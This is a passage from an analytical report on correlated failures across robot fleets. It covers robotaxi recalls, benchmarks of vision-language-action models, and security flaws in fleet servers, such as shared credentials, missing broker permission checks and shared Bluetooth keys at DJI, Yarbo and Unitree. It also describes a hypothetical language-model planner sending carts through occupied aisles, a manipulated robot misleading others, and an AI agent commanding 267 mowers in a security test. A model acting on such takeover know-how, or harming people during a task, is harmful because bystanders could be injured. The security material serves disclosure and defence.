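| Waymo: pickup towed at an angle | 444 | Two collisions minutes apart on 11 December 2023 | No injuries | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| Waymo: stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 | No collisions | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
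| Waymo: freeway construction zone | 3,871 | One on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven cars on 18 May 2026 | None listed | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Zoox: heavy smoke at a fire | 105 | One on 20 June 2026 | No injuries | 15 July 2026 |

The clearest case of a shared blind spot is a towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict how a vehicle in this position would move. One Waymo car hit the pickup from behind at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car then hit the pickup too. Waymo described such encounters as exceptionally rare, which is probably true per mile driven. But that rarity gave little protection that day, because the same tow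 truck encountered one Waymo car after another.

The school-bus fault came from two features that interacted badly. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and this had caused no known trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The first known event came about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The 12 citations average roughly one every four days among some 3,000 cars, and the last came while Waymo was still rolling out the repair. The repaired software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of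 its way.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its cars after an empty one drove into smoke at a fire in Las Vegas. The smoke hid the scene, and firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with help from remote staff, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then improved the software's detection of heavy smoke. It found no other event of this kind, so the recall is evidence of a weakness in 105 cars but not of a repeated failure. Other companies' cars had also got in the way of emergency crews. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the top US road safety official had described a "clear pattern" of such interference a week earlier.

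These errors recurred because the cars shared a defect, but each car failed only when it encountered the situation itself, unlike in Wuhan, where about 100 cars failed at roughly the same time. In the beta-factor model, these are common-cause failures, but an operator with a few rescuers could deal with them one by one. The greater concern is how long the defect lasts. The time from the first known event to the repair of the last car was 25 days at Zoox and 79 days in the construction-zone case.

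### Do copies in different places see different things?

Someone defending a shared model could reply that robots in different places see different scenes, so they will rarely fail together. The school-bus citations support this. So does the Zoox recall, since 105 cars with the same weakness drove for nearly three months and only one got into trouble.

Failures in construction zones are strong evidence that cars running the same model can make the same mistake on the same day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five events on one day in April 2026, in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks on the freeway. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, all on one day. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other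 hazards. Thirteen of the events in the report fell on three dates. Roadworks stay in one place for hours, and any car whose route leads there meets much the same cones and signs.

Weather can present the same problem across a whole city. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. A storm can flood many roads on the same evening, so many cars could meet this situation within an hour. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Because the recall included both generations, a company can't assume that its next model will be free of the previous model's weaknesses.

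On most days, most faults in a shared model don't make several robots fail at once, because the robots face different scenes. An outside event such as a storm, a power cut, a road closure or a public holiday can make those scenes alike, and then several robots may fail together. Even then, the number of failures is usually far below the size of the fleet. The seven cars that failed in the Bay Area were about 0.2% of those with the defect.

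Central control can raise or lower that share. A fleet manager that picks the fastest road may send one car after another into the same closure, but it can also close that road to every car as soon as one has trouble there. After both groups of events, Waymo restricted freeway driving, which takes far less time than changing the software. It later improved how it identifies planned roadworks in advance.

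### Repairs that left some of the problem

A programmer can often prove that a coding error has been fixed, but it is much harder to prove that a car will now recognise every closed lane. In November 2026, five months after the construction-zone repair, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had again entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and announced another recall over closed lanes. These events had caused no collisions or injuries, but Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

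In the same month, NHTSA also began examining whether Waymo's 2025 repair for school-bus violations had been adequate in 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents under review happened after the company had reported the repair complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

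At least one of the later incidents followed a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had its signals on. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. It did not crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) counts six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop, five of them ordinary passenger cars. A count of violations alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model still has its old defect or does worse than the drivers around it.

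### Experiments with robot arms

Researchers can use simulation to measure how well a model works under changed conditions, without waiting for accidents. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a harder version of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It changes the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. Each model gets one attempt at each of the 10,030 resulting variants.

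The table gives success rates in per cent for four vision-language-action models that had not trained on the changed scenes. The figures for OpenVLA and its improved version OpenVLA-OFT come from *LIBERO-Plus*, those for ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026), and the last row from *Leap-VLA* (2026). All the tests ran in simulation.

| Model | All changes | Camera position | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
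| OpenVLA | 15.6 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 |

ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of the original tasks, but a high score under standard conditions is weak evidence of how a model will perform after a change. Rearranging the objects cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 74.2% and OpenVLA's to 28.5%.

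Moving the camera usually reduces success the most. A cup then appears in a different part of the image, and a model that has learned to reach according to where things appear will reach for the wrong spot. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), another simulated test, pooled eight models and found 44.8% success with the camera strongly displaced, compared with 89.0% when the wrist camera's mounting was changed. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), also in simulation, the model with the best average on the unchanged tasks completed only 40% of the tasks with a changed camera. The largest drop is in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where the success rate of the researchers' own model fell by nearly 79 percentage points to 9.8%, although the model handled changes in background and lighting well.

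This weakness can be avoided. In simulations reported in *VersaCamVLA* (2026), the performance of a widely used model called π0.5 fell by 16 percentage points when the cameras were moved to positions it had not trained on. The performance of a model designed for varying camera arrangements fell by less than one point.

Tests on real robots are much smaller but have similar results. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a robot on a task with a headphone stand, using a camera position left out of its training. A model trained in the ordinary way on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, and one trained with the proposed method succeeded in 14. Closing a laptop lid was easier, and the new method succeeded all 30 times. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) repeated some of its simulated tests on a real Franka arm with two cameras, and both models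 tested did substantially worse under most visual disturbances.

The risk to a fleet depends partly on how many robots a change affects at once. A knocked camera affects one robot, but if the factory moves the camera mount by two centimetres, the entire new batch is affected. New lamps or rearranged shelves affect every robot in the building. So Leap-VLA, which tolerates a moved camera fairly well, could still be a poor choice for a warehouse about to change its lighting. Leap-VLA and ABot-M0 have almost opposite weaknesses, which is one reason to consider running different models in one fleet.

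These experiments used one arm at a time, so they did not measure how often copies fail together. Each variant was also tried only once, so a failure could be due to chance rather than because the model always fails in that scene.

### Three risks that a network adds

Robots that never connect to anything can share a blind spot. Nguyen and colleagues describe three further risks that arise when robots exchange information.

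Staleness means information is out of date by the time a robot uses it. A humanoid that stumbles is no longer where its partner expects it, and a cloud planner may send a cart down an aisle that a person has entered since the last report. Models differ in how well they tolerate old information. *LIBERO-VPro* tested two models on a real arm with delayed camera images during a short task of moving an object. π0.5 still succeeded every time, while the other model's success rate fell from 80% to 40%.

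Failures are correlated when several robots fail together because they depend on the same communication or coordination process. If many of them transmit at once, for example, the information they share can become stale for all of them. A flaw in their shared model makes this worse, because the robots may all react to the stale information in the same wrong way.

Propagation means that errors or malicious behaviour spread from one robot to others through what they share. A corrupted contribution to joint training can damage the model that every robot later receives. In teams of robots controlled by language models, a manipulated robot can mislead the others. People's trust can spread too, since someone who has found one robot reliable may expect the same of the rest.

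To limit these risks, Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking that information is up to date before a robot acts on it, and verifying shared knowledge before it goes to the whole fleet. There is little evidence on how much harm to expect. Only two of the studies they reviewed report humanoids falling because of communication delays, and both used simulated robots.

### When the planner's own judgement is wrong

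A planner can have fresh, accurate information and still choose badly, which partly explains several of the Waymo faults. The cars had stopped for the school bus before deciding to move, and had detected the flooded lane before driving on too far, so better cameras would not have helped. Another recall followed a collision in a group of cases from November 2026 involving manual traffic control. In that collision, a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

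A language model that plans a robot's work could also act on wrong information about its situation. Suppose a technician tests a new warehouse planner in simulation and then connects it to the real floor without changing its instructions. If the planner treats reports of people in the aisles as part of the exercise, it may send carts through them. Neither a heartbeat nor a signature check would raise an alarm. If each robot had its own copy of the planner, the same outdated instructions would cause the same error in every copy.

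Feng and colleagues argue that filtering a model's text is not enough, because an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a dangerous movement. They propose checking each planned action against the robot's physical limits and its surroundings. Knowing the physical limits is enough to reject a lift that is too heavy for the robot, but rejecting a drive into an occupied aisle also requires reliable information about where people are.

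Asking a second copy of the same model to review the plan is easy, but the copy may share the error, especially if it receives the same false premise. A person is more likely to notice a mistake that the model cannot detect. But people also make mistakes. The remote agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer that released only one car, while a bad plan from a cloud planner can go to every robot on the floor if a person approves it.

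## When an intruder gains control of the fleet server

An intruder who can send orders through a fleet's server can affect as many robots as a faulty planner can, and can also choose what they do and when. Gaining this access has sometimes taken little skill. In the best-documented cases, from hospitals and homes, the server accepted requests or commands from unauthorized people because it either did not check who they were or checked and then gave everyone the same powers.

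### Who is connecting, and which robots they may command

Authentication checks who is connecting to a server, and authorisation checks what that person or machine may do there. A hotel authenticates guests by checking their passports and authorises each one by issuing a card that opens one room. If the card opened every room, checking passports more carefully would not protect the other guests.

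In a robot fleet, the message broker does much of this work. To connect, an app or robot must present a credential, often a token (a long code that the maker's server issues after login). The broker also needs a list of the channels each user may read or send on. Without limits on reading, any customer can see every robot's reports, which may include floor plans of other people's homes, and if sending is also unrestricted, any customer can command every robot.

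Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages between robot and broker, but it does not close this gap, because the broker decrypts each message and passes it to everyone allowed to receive it. Without an access list, everyone with an account is allowed to receive it.

Some makers put the same credential in every robot or every copy of the app. The broker then cannot distinguish one owner from another, so it cannot give them different permissions. The table shows how many robots a single credential gives access to in each case.

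| | Broker checks permission for each robot | Broker does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner has a separate credential | That owner's robots | The whole fleet |
| All owners share one credential | The whole fleet | The whole fleet |

Suppose a maker has sold 7,000 robots, and each owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of having a credential stolen. Thieves then get about seven credentials a year. With separate credentials and a permission check, they can reach about seven robots. Without the check, a thief with one credential can reach all 7,000, and the chance of at least one theft in the year is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. An intruder may not need to steal a credential, since anyone who buys a robot gets a valid one.

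### Aethon's hospital carts, 2022

Aethon's TUG robots deliver medicines and supplies in hospitals. In late 2021, a researcher from the security company Cynerio who was working at a customer's hospital noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors. Investigating the traffic led to the TUG Home Base Server, which manages the hospital's robots, and eventually to the discovery of five flaws. Cynerio's *JekyllBot:5* (2022) describes them.

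Two of the flaws were missing authorisation checks that could let an outsider create administrator accounts or obtain scrambled passwords. Another, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, allowed an outsider "to take control of TUG robots" without logging in, according to CISA's April 2022 advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. The last two were in the web console and could expose hospital staff to hostile code. Cynerio traced the problems to a design that ran security checks in the user's browser instead of on the server. Users control their own browsers, so they can bypass any check that runs there.

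Cynerio's researchers sent commands to robots through the server and viewed the robots' camera feeds. The first hospital had not connected its server to the internet, but the researchers found several other hospitals, in the United States and elsewhere, that had. They reported that they could control those hospitals' robots from their own laboratory, but did not say how far they moved the robots.

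According to Cynerio, an intruder could in principle have cancelled deliveries, opened medicine drawers, held up lifts or steered carts into people. The researchers wrote that they had not tried most of these because doing so would have been dangerous. Steering a cart into someone is the least certain, since the cart's sensors should stop it whatever commands the server sends. However, an intruder could also switch off the laser the cart navigates by, and Cynerio reported no test of whether the cart would then still stop for a person.

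Each hospital had its own server, so one intrusion would have reached only the carts in that hospital. With thousands of TUGs in hundreds of hospitals, that is perhaps ten or twenty carts. But every version of the server software before version 24 had the flaws, so an intruder could have repeated the attack wherever a server was exposed.

Cynerio warned the hospitals and reported the flaws to Aethon through CISA before publishing anything, and Aethon had largely finished the repair by the time the public heard of them. Aethon fixed the flaws in version 24, which at some hospitals also required new firmware and an operating system update on the robots. Meanwhile, it tightened the firewalls at hospitals known to be vulnerable. *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, reported on 13 April that Aethon had checked every site for an active firewall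 and the new software.

### DJI's vacuum cleaners, February 2026

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote an app that logged in with his own vacuum's token. Roughly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries responded to it. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's message broker had authenticated him correctly but did not limit which channels a customer could read.

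Azdoufal demonstrated this to a reporter on 10 February, as The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes. In nine minutes his laptop listed 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. He also opened the camera on his own vacuum without entering its security PIN.

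The reporter saw Azdoufal access the robots' reports and maps, but did not see him drive a stranger's vacuum. By then, DJI had blocked movement, camera and microphone access to other people's machines. Azdoufal says he had tested remote control and live video earlier with a friend. Headlines such as Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) go further than what the reporter saw. The stronger claim is still plausible, at least for cameras, because DJI acknowledged that strangers could in theory have watched live video.

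DJI released a first fix on 8 February, but it did not reach all the servers. About half an hour before thousands of vacuums appeared on Azdoufal's screen, a company spokesperson told The Verge that the problem had been solved. A second fix on 10 February covered the remaining servers, and by the next morning his app could not reach any robots, including his own. Owners did not have to do anything. DJI fixed the PIN flaw by late February and paid a $30,000 reward for one discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

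DJI said in its defence that the vacuums had always encrypted their connection to its servers, but this did not protect the messages from Azdoufal, who received them after the broker had decrypted them. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* lists three security certifications that the Romo already held, so certification of a robot is evidently weak evidence that the servers behind it check permissions.

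### Yarbo's yard robots, May 2026

A hijacked robot vacuum is mainly a threat to privacy, but Yarbo's robots could also injure people. They weigh about 90 kilograms, climb slopes on tank treads and can carry mower blades or a snowblower. On 7 May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris published several flaws in them, after tracking more than 11,000 robots worldwide. WFMD, a US radio station, cited his report but said roughly 6,000 were affected. The larger figure may include machines that were no longer active, and neither count comes from the company.

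Makris had found a remote access service that Yarbo installed on every robot so that its engineers could diagnose faults. Owners could not turn it off or permanently change the administrator password, which was the same on every robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the disclosure record for the access service, gives the flaw a severity score of only 7.2 because an intruder would need an administrator's password to use it, but a password shared by every robot was little protection. According to the record, the flaw could compromise the whole fleet when combined with the shared password and the open messaging system. A severity score for one flaw can therefore understate the danger when a product has several.

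The messaging system had two faults of its own, which Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec reported to CISA. CISA's advisory *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (ICSA-26-162-01, 2026) lists them separately. Every copy of the Yarbo app contained the same credential for the broker, and the broker did not check which robots a user was entitled to command. CISA pointed out that even without the shared credential, any one stolen credential would still have given access to the entire fleet.

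In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes how Makris, in Germany, took over a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York and turned it with an on-screen joystick while Hollister watched the video. Later, with an owner's permission, Hollister lay down in front of a Yarbo robot in California to find out whether it would detect him and stop. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him until Makris reversed its direction. The blades were off, and the robot approached backwards so that its treads would touch him first.

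The test showed that a distant intruder could drive one of these robots onto a person and that its sensors did not prevent this, at least in reverse. Makris also said he could start the blades, and that if someone pressed the emergency stop button, he could release it with another remote command. Hollister reported no test of either claim. If the second claim is true, a person next to the machine cannot rely on the button. No one commanded thousands of robots at once, though nothing in the messaging system would have prevented it.

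Yarbo did not repair the flaws before they became public. Makris first contacted the company on 12 April, and its customer support assured him that the remote access was safe. He then published his findings without waiting for a repair. Researchers generally avoid this because it informs attackers too, and for about a day anyone could read about flaws that were still open on thousands of bladed machines. The day after publication, a co-founder confirmed that "the core technical findings are accurate", and Yarbo (2026) announced in the same statement that it had temporarily disabled the remote access service and reset the administrator passwords. Nearly four weeks of private warnings had not led the company to take these steps.

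The lasting repair took longer because it had to change how the robots and the app log in. The Verge (2026) reported that Yarbo began giving each robot its own administrator password, starting with the first 1,000 machines. A later update replaced the robots' shared broker credential with a separate certificate for each robot, and the app now uses the customer's own login. Yarbo says users and devices can command only robots that they own or that an owner has shared with them. These changes address both faults in CISA's advisory, but a robot that stays offline does not receive its part of the repair. Yarbo's published updates do not mention any change to the emergency stop.

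### An intruder with the company's own access

Permission lists stop customers from reaching each other's robots, but they don't stop someone who controls the broker or has an administrator's account on it, because that person can change the lists. The manufacturer's staff may have similar powers. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre told The Verge that storing DJI's data on American servers would not stop the company's employees in China from accessing it.

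Researchers from the security firms Alias Robotics and IOActive showed how an intruder can gain control of a smaller fleet of autonomous lawnmowers. They tested a Hookii Neomow with an AI agent they had built to find security flaws. Every Hookii mower held the same broker credential, and the broker still had its default administrator login. Starting from one mower, the agent found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026).

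Yarbo's answer is to restrict remote diagnosis to named staff, require the owner's consent, and record who connected, when and why. The consent requirement could stop an intruder if the robot itself enforces it, but an intruder who controls the company's server can probably bypass any check enforced there. The records help only after an intrusion, and only if the intruder cannot erase them.

### Unitree's robots, which could infect each other

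An attacker can take over many robots without controlling a server. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models from the Chinese maker Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. The robots use Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, during Wi-Fi setup. They all had the same encryption keys for this link and did not properly check the data they received over it, so an attacker within range could take complete control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that an infected robot could find others nearby and infect them.

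Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted a robot. They inferred from the flaw that an attack could spread from one robot to another, but the article mentions no test of this.

Such an infection would spread more slowly than an attack through a server, and only to robots within radio range. If each infected robot took ten minutes to infect one more, the number infected in a warehouse where robots constantly pass each other would double every ten minutes and reach 1,000 in about an hour and 40 minutes. An attack through the server could reach the same robots in seconds. An intruder in a maker's cloud can also reach every connected robot in every country, while a Unitree robot alone in a laboratory would be safe from the radio infection until an attacker or an infected robot came within range.

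The radio flaw is harder to fix and contain. DJI fixed its main flaw by changing its own servers, while Unitree had to update every robot, and Makris warned that an intruder could block further updates on a robot they already controlled. Unplugging the server or dividing the network into zones would not stop nearby robots from exchanging radio signals. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn Bluetooth off and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

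The researchers had told Unitree about the flaw in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Unitree's older Go1 robot dog had a weakness in a central service. Without logging in, anyone who found the service could see where the robots were and watch live video from those online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). They could also control any robot whose owner had kept the default password. Makris and Finisterre confirmed this on each other's robots.

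Robots in a fleet don't technically need to share secrets. Sabouri (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic keys. An intruder who extracts the keys from one Spot therefore shouldn't be able to use them on another, though this evidence comes from public documents, not from testing the robots.

### Attacks on record

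None of the advisories, disclosures or news reports on these cases describes a malicious takeover of a whole fleet that caused physical harm. CISA knew of no public exploitation of the Yarbo flaws when it published its advisory on 11 June 2026. In April 2025, the agency still listed exploitation of one of the Aethon flaws as "none", in an assessment reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2022-1066* (2022).

Attackers have hijacked robots on a smaller scale. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in people's homes and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse, according to The Verge's report on DJI. The report does not mention injuries or control of the entire fleet.

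Two other events can look like exceptions. In the Yarbo demonstration, Hollister was in real danger, but he had agreed to the test and was not hurt. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nonetheless classes the demonstration as an event that led directly to harm. IOActive cites the death of a woman when an industrial robot restarted at a factory in Alabama to show what a deliberate attack could do, but that was an accident with one machine.

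News outlets would almost certainly have reported an intruder injuring people with hundreds of robots at once, so the lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that this has not happened. It is much weaker evidence that there have been no small or quiet intrusions. An owner whose mower drives into a fence will probably suspect a bug, and Yarbo only began to build proper records of remote access after Makris published. DJI attributed nearly all the suspicious activity it found to researchers testing their own devices, but told The Verge of "a handful of potential exceptions". DJI later reported no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

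The skill that such attacks used to require may also partly explain the record so far. IOActive argues that AI tools now let one consultant do in hours what used to take weeks. The company sells security assessments, so it has an interest in saying this, but Azdoufal's experience supports the claim. He was not a security professional, yet with an AI assistant he accidentally gained access to a fleet of 7,000 robots.

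## How sprayers, lifters and vehicles become dangerous

In 2024, hackers hijacked robot vacuum cleaners and used them to chase pets. They could have crushed someone if they had had the same control over a forklift, and a faulty update or a mistyped setting could also make a forklift crush someone. The harm a wrong command can do depends mostly on the machine that carries it out and on what keeps people away from that machine.

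### Four questions about a useful machine

The features that make a machine useful are often the ones that can hurt someone. A forklift is useful because it can raise a tonne of goods above head height, but that load could fall on someone. Engineers therefore start a hazard analysis from normal use and identify what energy or substance the machine holds, who could come into contact with it, and what normally keeps them apart. For a fleet, they also need to identify which of those protections depend on a central command or setting.

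| Machine | What can cause harm | Who is exposed | What normally keeps them apart | What a server may supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm sprayer | Pesticide | Field workers, neighbours | Field boundary, wind limit, waiting time before re-entry | Map, schedule, wind limit |
| Disinfection robot | Ultraviolet light or chemical mist | Patients, cleaners | A closed, empty room | Room list, start command |
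| Driverless forklift | Its own motion, a raised load | Workers on foot | Scanner, marked lanes | Route, speed limit, lift height |
| Patient lift | The patient's height above the floor | Patient, carer | Sling, latch, a carer at the controls | Usually nothing |
| Delivery cart or robotaxi | Its motion, the space it takes up | Pedestrians, anyone who needs the way clear | Sensors, brakes, choice of stopping place | Route, stop and restart commands |

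A safeguard that comes from the server can fail together with the command it should guard against, as the geofence in Orlando did when it turned with the misaligned show. If someone loads the wrong hospital map, a cart's route and speed limit may both be wrong, but a scanner with its own fixed settings would still work.

Engineers can't sort commands into safe and dangerous in advance. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the same action can have very different results in different physical situations, so checking it once before it starts is not enough. For example, lowering a forklift's forks is routine, but it is dangerous if someone is kneeling under them.

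Most official injury figures concern machines that people drove or operated. They are good evidence of how a type of machine injures people, but weak evidence of how often a robot version would injure them. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) noted that robot injuries were hard to count because US records had no standard codes for them.

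### Sprayers

A sprayer has to release its contents in the right place, at the right time and with nobody there. On a farm, the place is usually defined by a boundary on a digital map. If the map is a few metres off, the robot will spray a footpath as if it were crop. Wind can also carry the spray beyond a correct boundary, and a server that relies on a weather station several kilometres away may allow spraying in a field where the wind is too strong.

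US farm rules require whoever applies a pesticide to stop if other people enter a set zone around the equipment. The product's label also gives a waiting time before workers may go back into the field. Even if every robot works perfectly, if the central server records the wrong field as treated, a manager may send pickers into the one a robot has just sprayed before the waiting time is over.

Disinfection robots use strong ultraviolet lamps, which can injure eyes and skin, or chemical mists, which can harm people who breathe them. Hospitals therefore run them in empty rooms. But the server has only a record that the room is empty, and a patient may be in the bathroom or a cleaner may have returned. A motion sensor helps, though it can miss someone who is asleep or behind a partition. The best protection is probably a person who checks the room, closes the door and starts the robot from outside.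 A hospital loses this check if it lets the server start the robots automatically to save staff time.

A sprayer can remain dangerous after its wheels stop. If the nozzles stay open, all the spray lands in one spot, so a stop command also has to close the valves or, on an ultraviolet robot, switch off the lamp. Ultraviolet exposure then ends at once, but mist stays in the air until the ventilation clears it. A fleet-wide stop designed for delivery carts could leave a sprayer running.

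There appears to be no documented case of a fault in central control causing a fleet of sprayers to injure people. The records have gaps, so a small incident could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How hard a moving machine hits

A moving machine's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A loaded carrier weighing 1,500 kg and moving at 1.5 m/s has about 1,700 joules. A 0.725 kg drone flying at 15 m/s has about 80 joules. A 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 m/s has 225 joules, which Sabouri considers enough to injure someone severely.

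Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed but only in proportion to mass, so a wrong speed setting matters more than an equally wrong load. If a server doubled the carrier's speed limit to 3 m/s, the carrier's kinetic energy at that limit would quadruple to 6,750 joules. Its braking distance would also roughly quadruple, so a scanner set for the lower speed might detect a person too late.

Kinetic energy alone is a poor guide to injury, because a heavy machine usually keeps most of its energy and pushes the person along. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, model the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents soft tissue. The energy that goes into compressing the tissue is

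*E* = ½ × (*m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)) × *v*²

where *m*ᵣ is the robot's effective mass, *m*ₕ is the effective mass of the body part and *v* is the speed at which they meet. The usual value of *m*ₕ for a forearm is 2 kg, because the arm can swing away. For the leg of a standing person it is 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a leg that is carrying someone cannot swing back.

| Machine | Kinetic energy | Energy into a standing person's leg | Energy into a free forearm |
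|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 0.725 kg at 15 m/s | 80 J | 80 J | 60 J |
| Four-legged robot, 50 kg at 3 m/s | 225 J | 135 J | 9 J |
| Loaded carrier, 1,500 kg at 1.5 m/s | 1,700 J | 80 J | 2 J |
| Car, 2,000 kg at 50 km/h | 190,000 J | 7,000 J | 190 J |

The carrier has about 20 times the drone's kinetic energy, but both would transfer about 80 joules to a standing person's leg. These figures only give a sense of scale, because real tissue does not behave like a simple spring in a hard collision.

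The carrier becomes far more dangerous if the leg is against a wall and cannot move away. Zanella and colleagues treat the trapped leg as having infinite mass, so all 1,700 joules can go into it, and the motor may keep pushing afterwards. The main danger from a heavy, slow machine is being trapped, whereas the main danger from a light, fast one is the first blow. Doubling the carrier's mass to 3,000 kg would raise the energy of the first blow only from about 80 joules to 82, but would double the energy available to crush someone.

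### What a body can tolerate

The force of a contact, the area it acts on and the body part it hits also affect the injury. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robot arms that work beside people, sets limits for each part of the body. The 2025 edition of the main industrial robot standard includes them unchanged, according to Zanella and colleagues. The table gives some of the limits for a trapped body part, as listed in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. Ten newtons (N) is about the weight of one kilogram.

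| Body part | Force limit | Pressure limit, depending on the exact spot |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220 to 250 N/cm² |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 210 to 220 N/cm² |

The limits are twice as high for a brief blow to a body part that can move away, except for the head. A contact has to meet both the force and the pressure limit. A push of 100 N through a flat pad of 10 cm² produces 10 N/cm², and it meets both limits for every body part in the table except the face, where 100 N is too much force. The same push through a corner of 0.5 cm² produces 200 N/cm², which is too much for the chest. A robot that was safe with a padded gripper can therefore become unsafe when someone fits a narrow tool, even if its software hasn't changed. DGUV also warns that a soft, wide contact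 can still overload deeper tissue or knock a person over.

These limits can be used to estimate how slowly the carrier would have to move to touch someone safely. A body part can absorb *F*²/2*k* joules before the force reaches the limit *F*, where *k* is the stiffness of the tissue. For a brief blow to the lower leg, *F* is 260 N and *k* is 60,000 N/m, which gives about 0.56 joules. The carrier's 80 joules are about 140 times that. To stay within the limit, it could move no faster than about 0.13 m/s, less than a tenth of its working speed, so a heavy carrier has to stop before it touches anyone.

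The limits mark the start of pain or slight injury, so exceeding them does not necessarily cause serious harm. The pressure values come from tests on 100 healthy adults, so they are a poor guide to what frail patients or children can tolerate. DGUV's guidance also does not cover service and medical robots, so the figures are only a point of comparison for a hospital cart.

ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* (2025), which sets limits for machines in general, is stricter, allowing at most 43 N on a trapped body part. ISO sent the draft back to committee in February 2026. The draft covers only adults and excludes injuries from falls after contact. Falls could be the main danger in a hospital ward, because a nudge too weak to bruise a warehouse worker can knock over an 85-year-old with a walking frame.

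### Lifters

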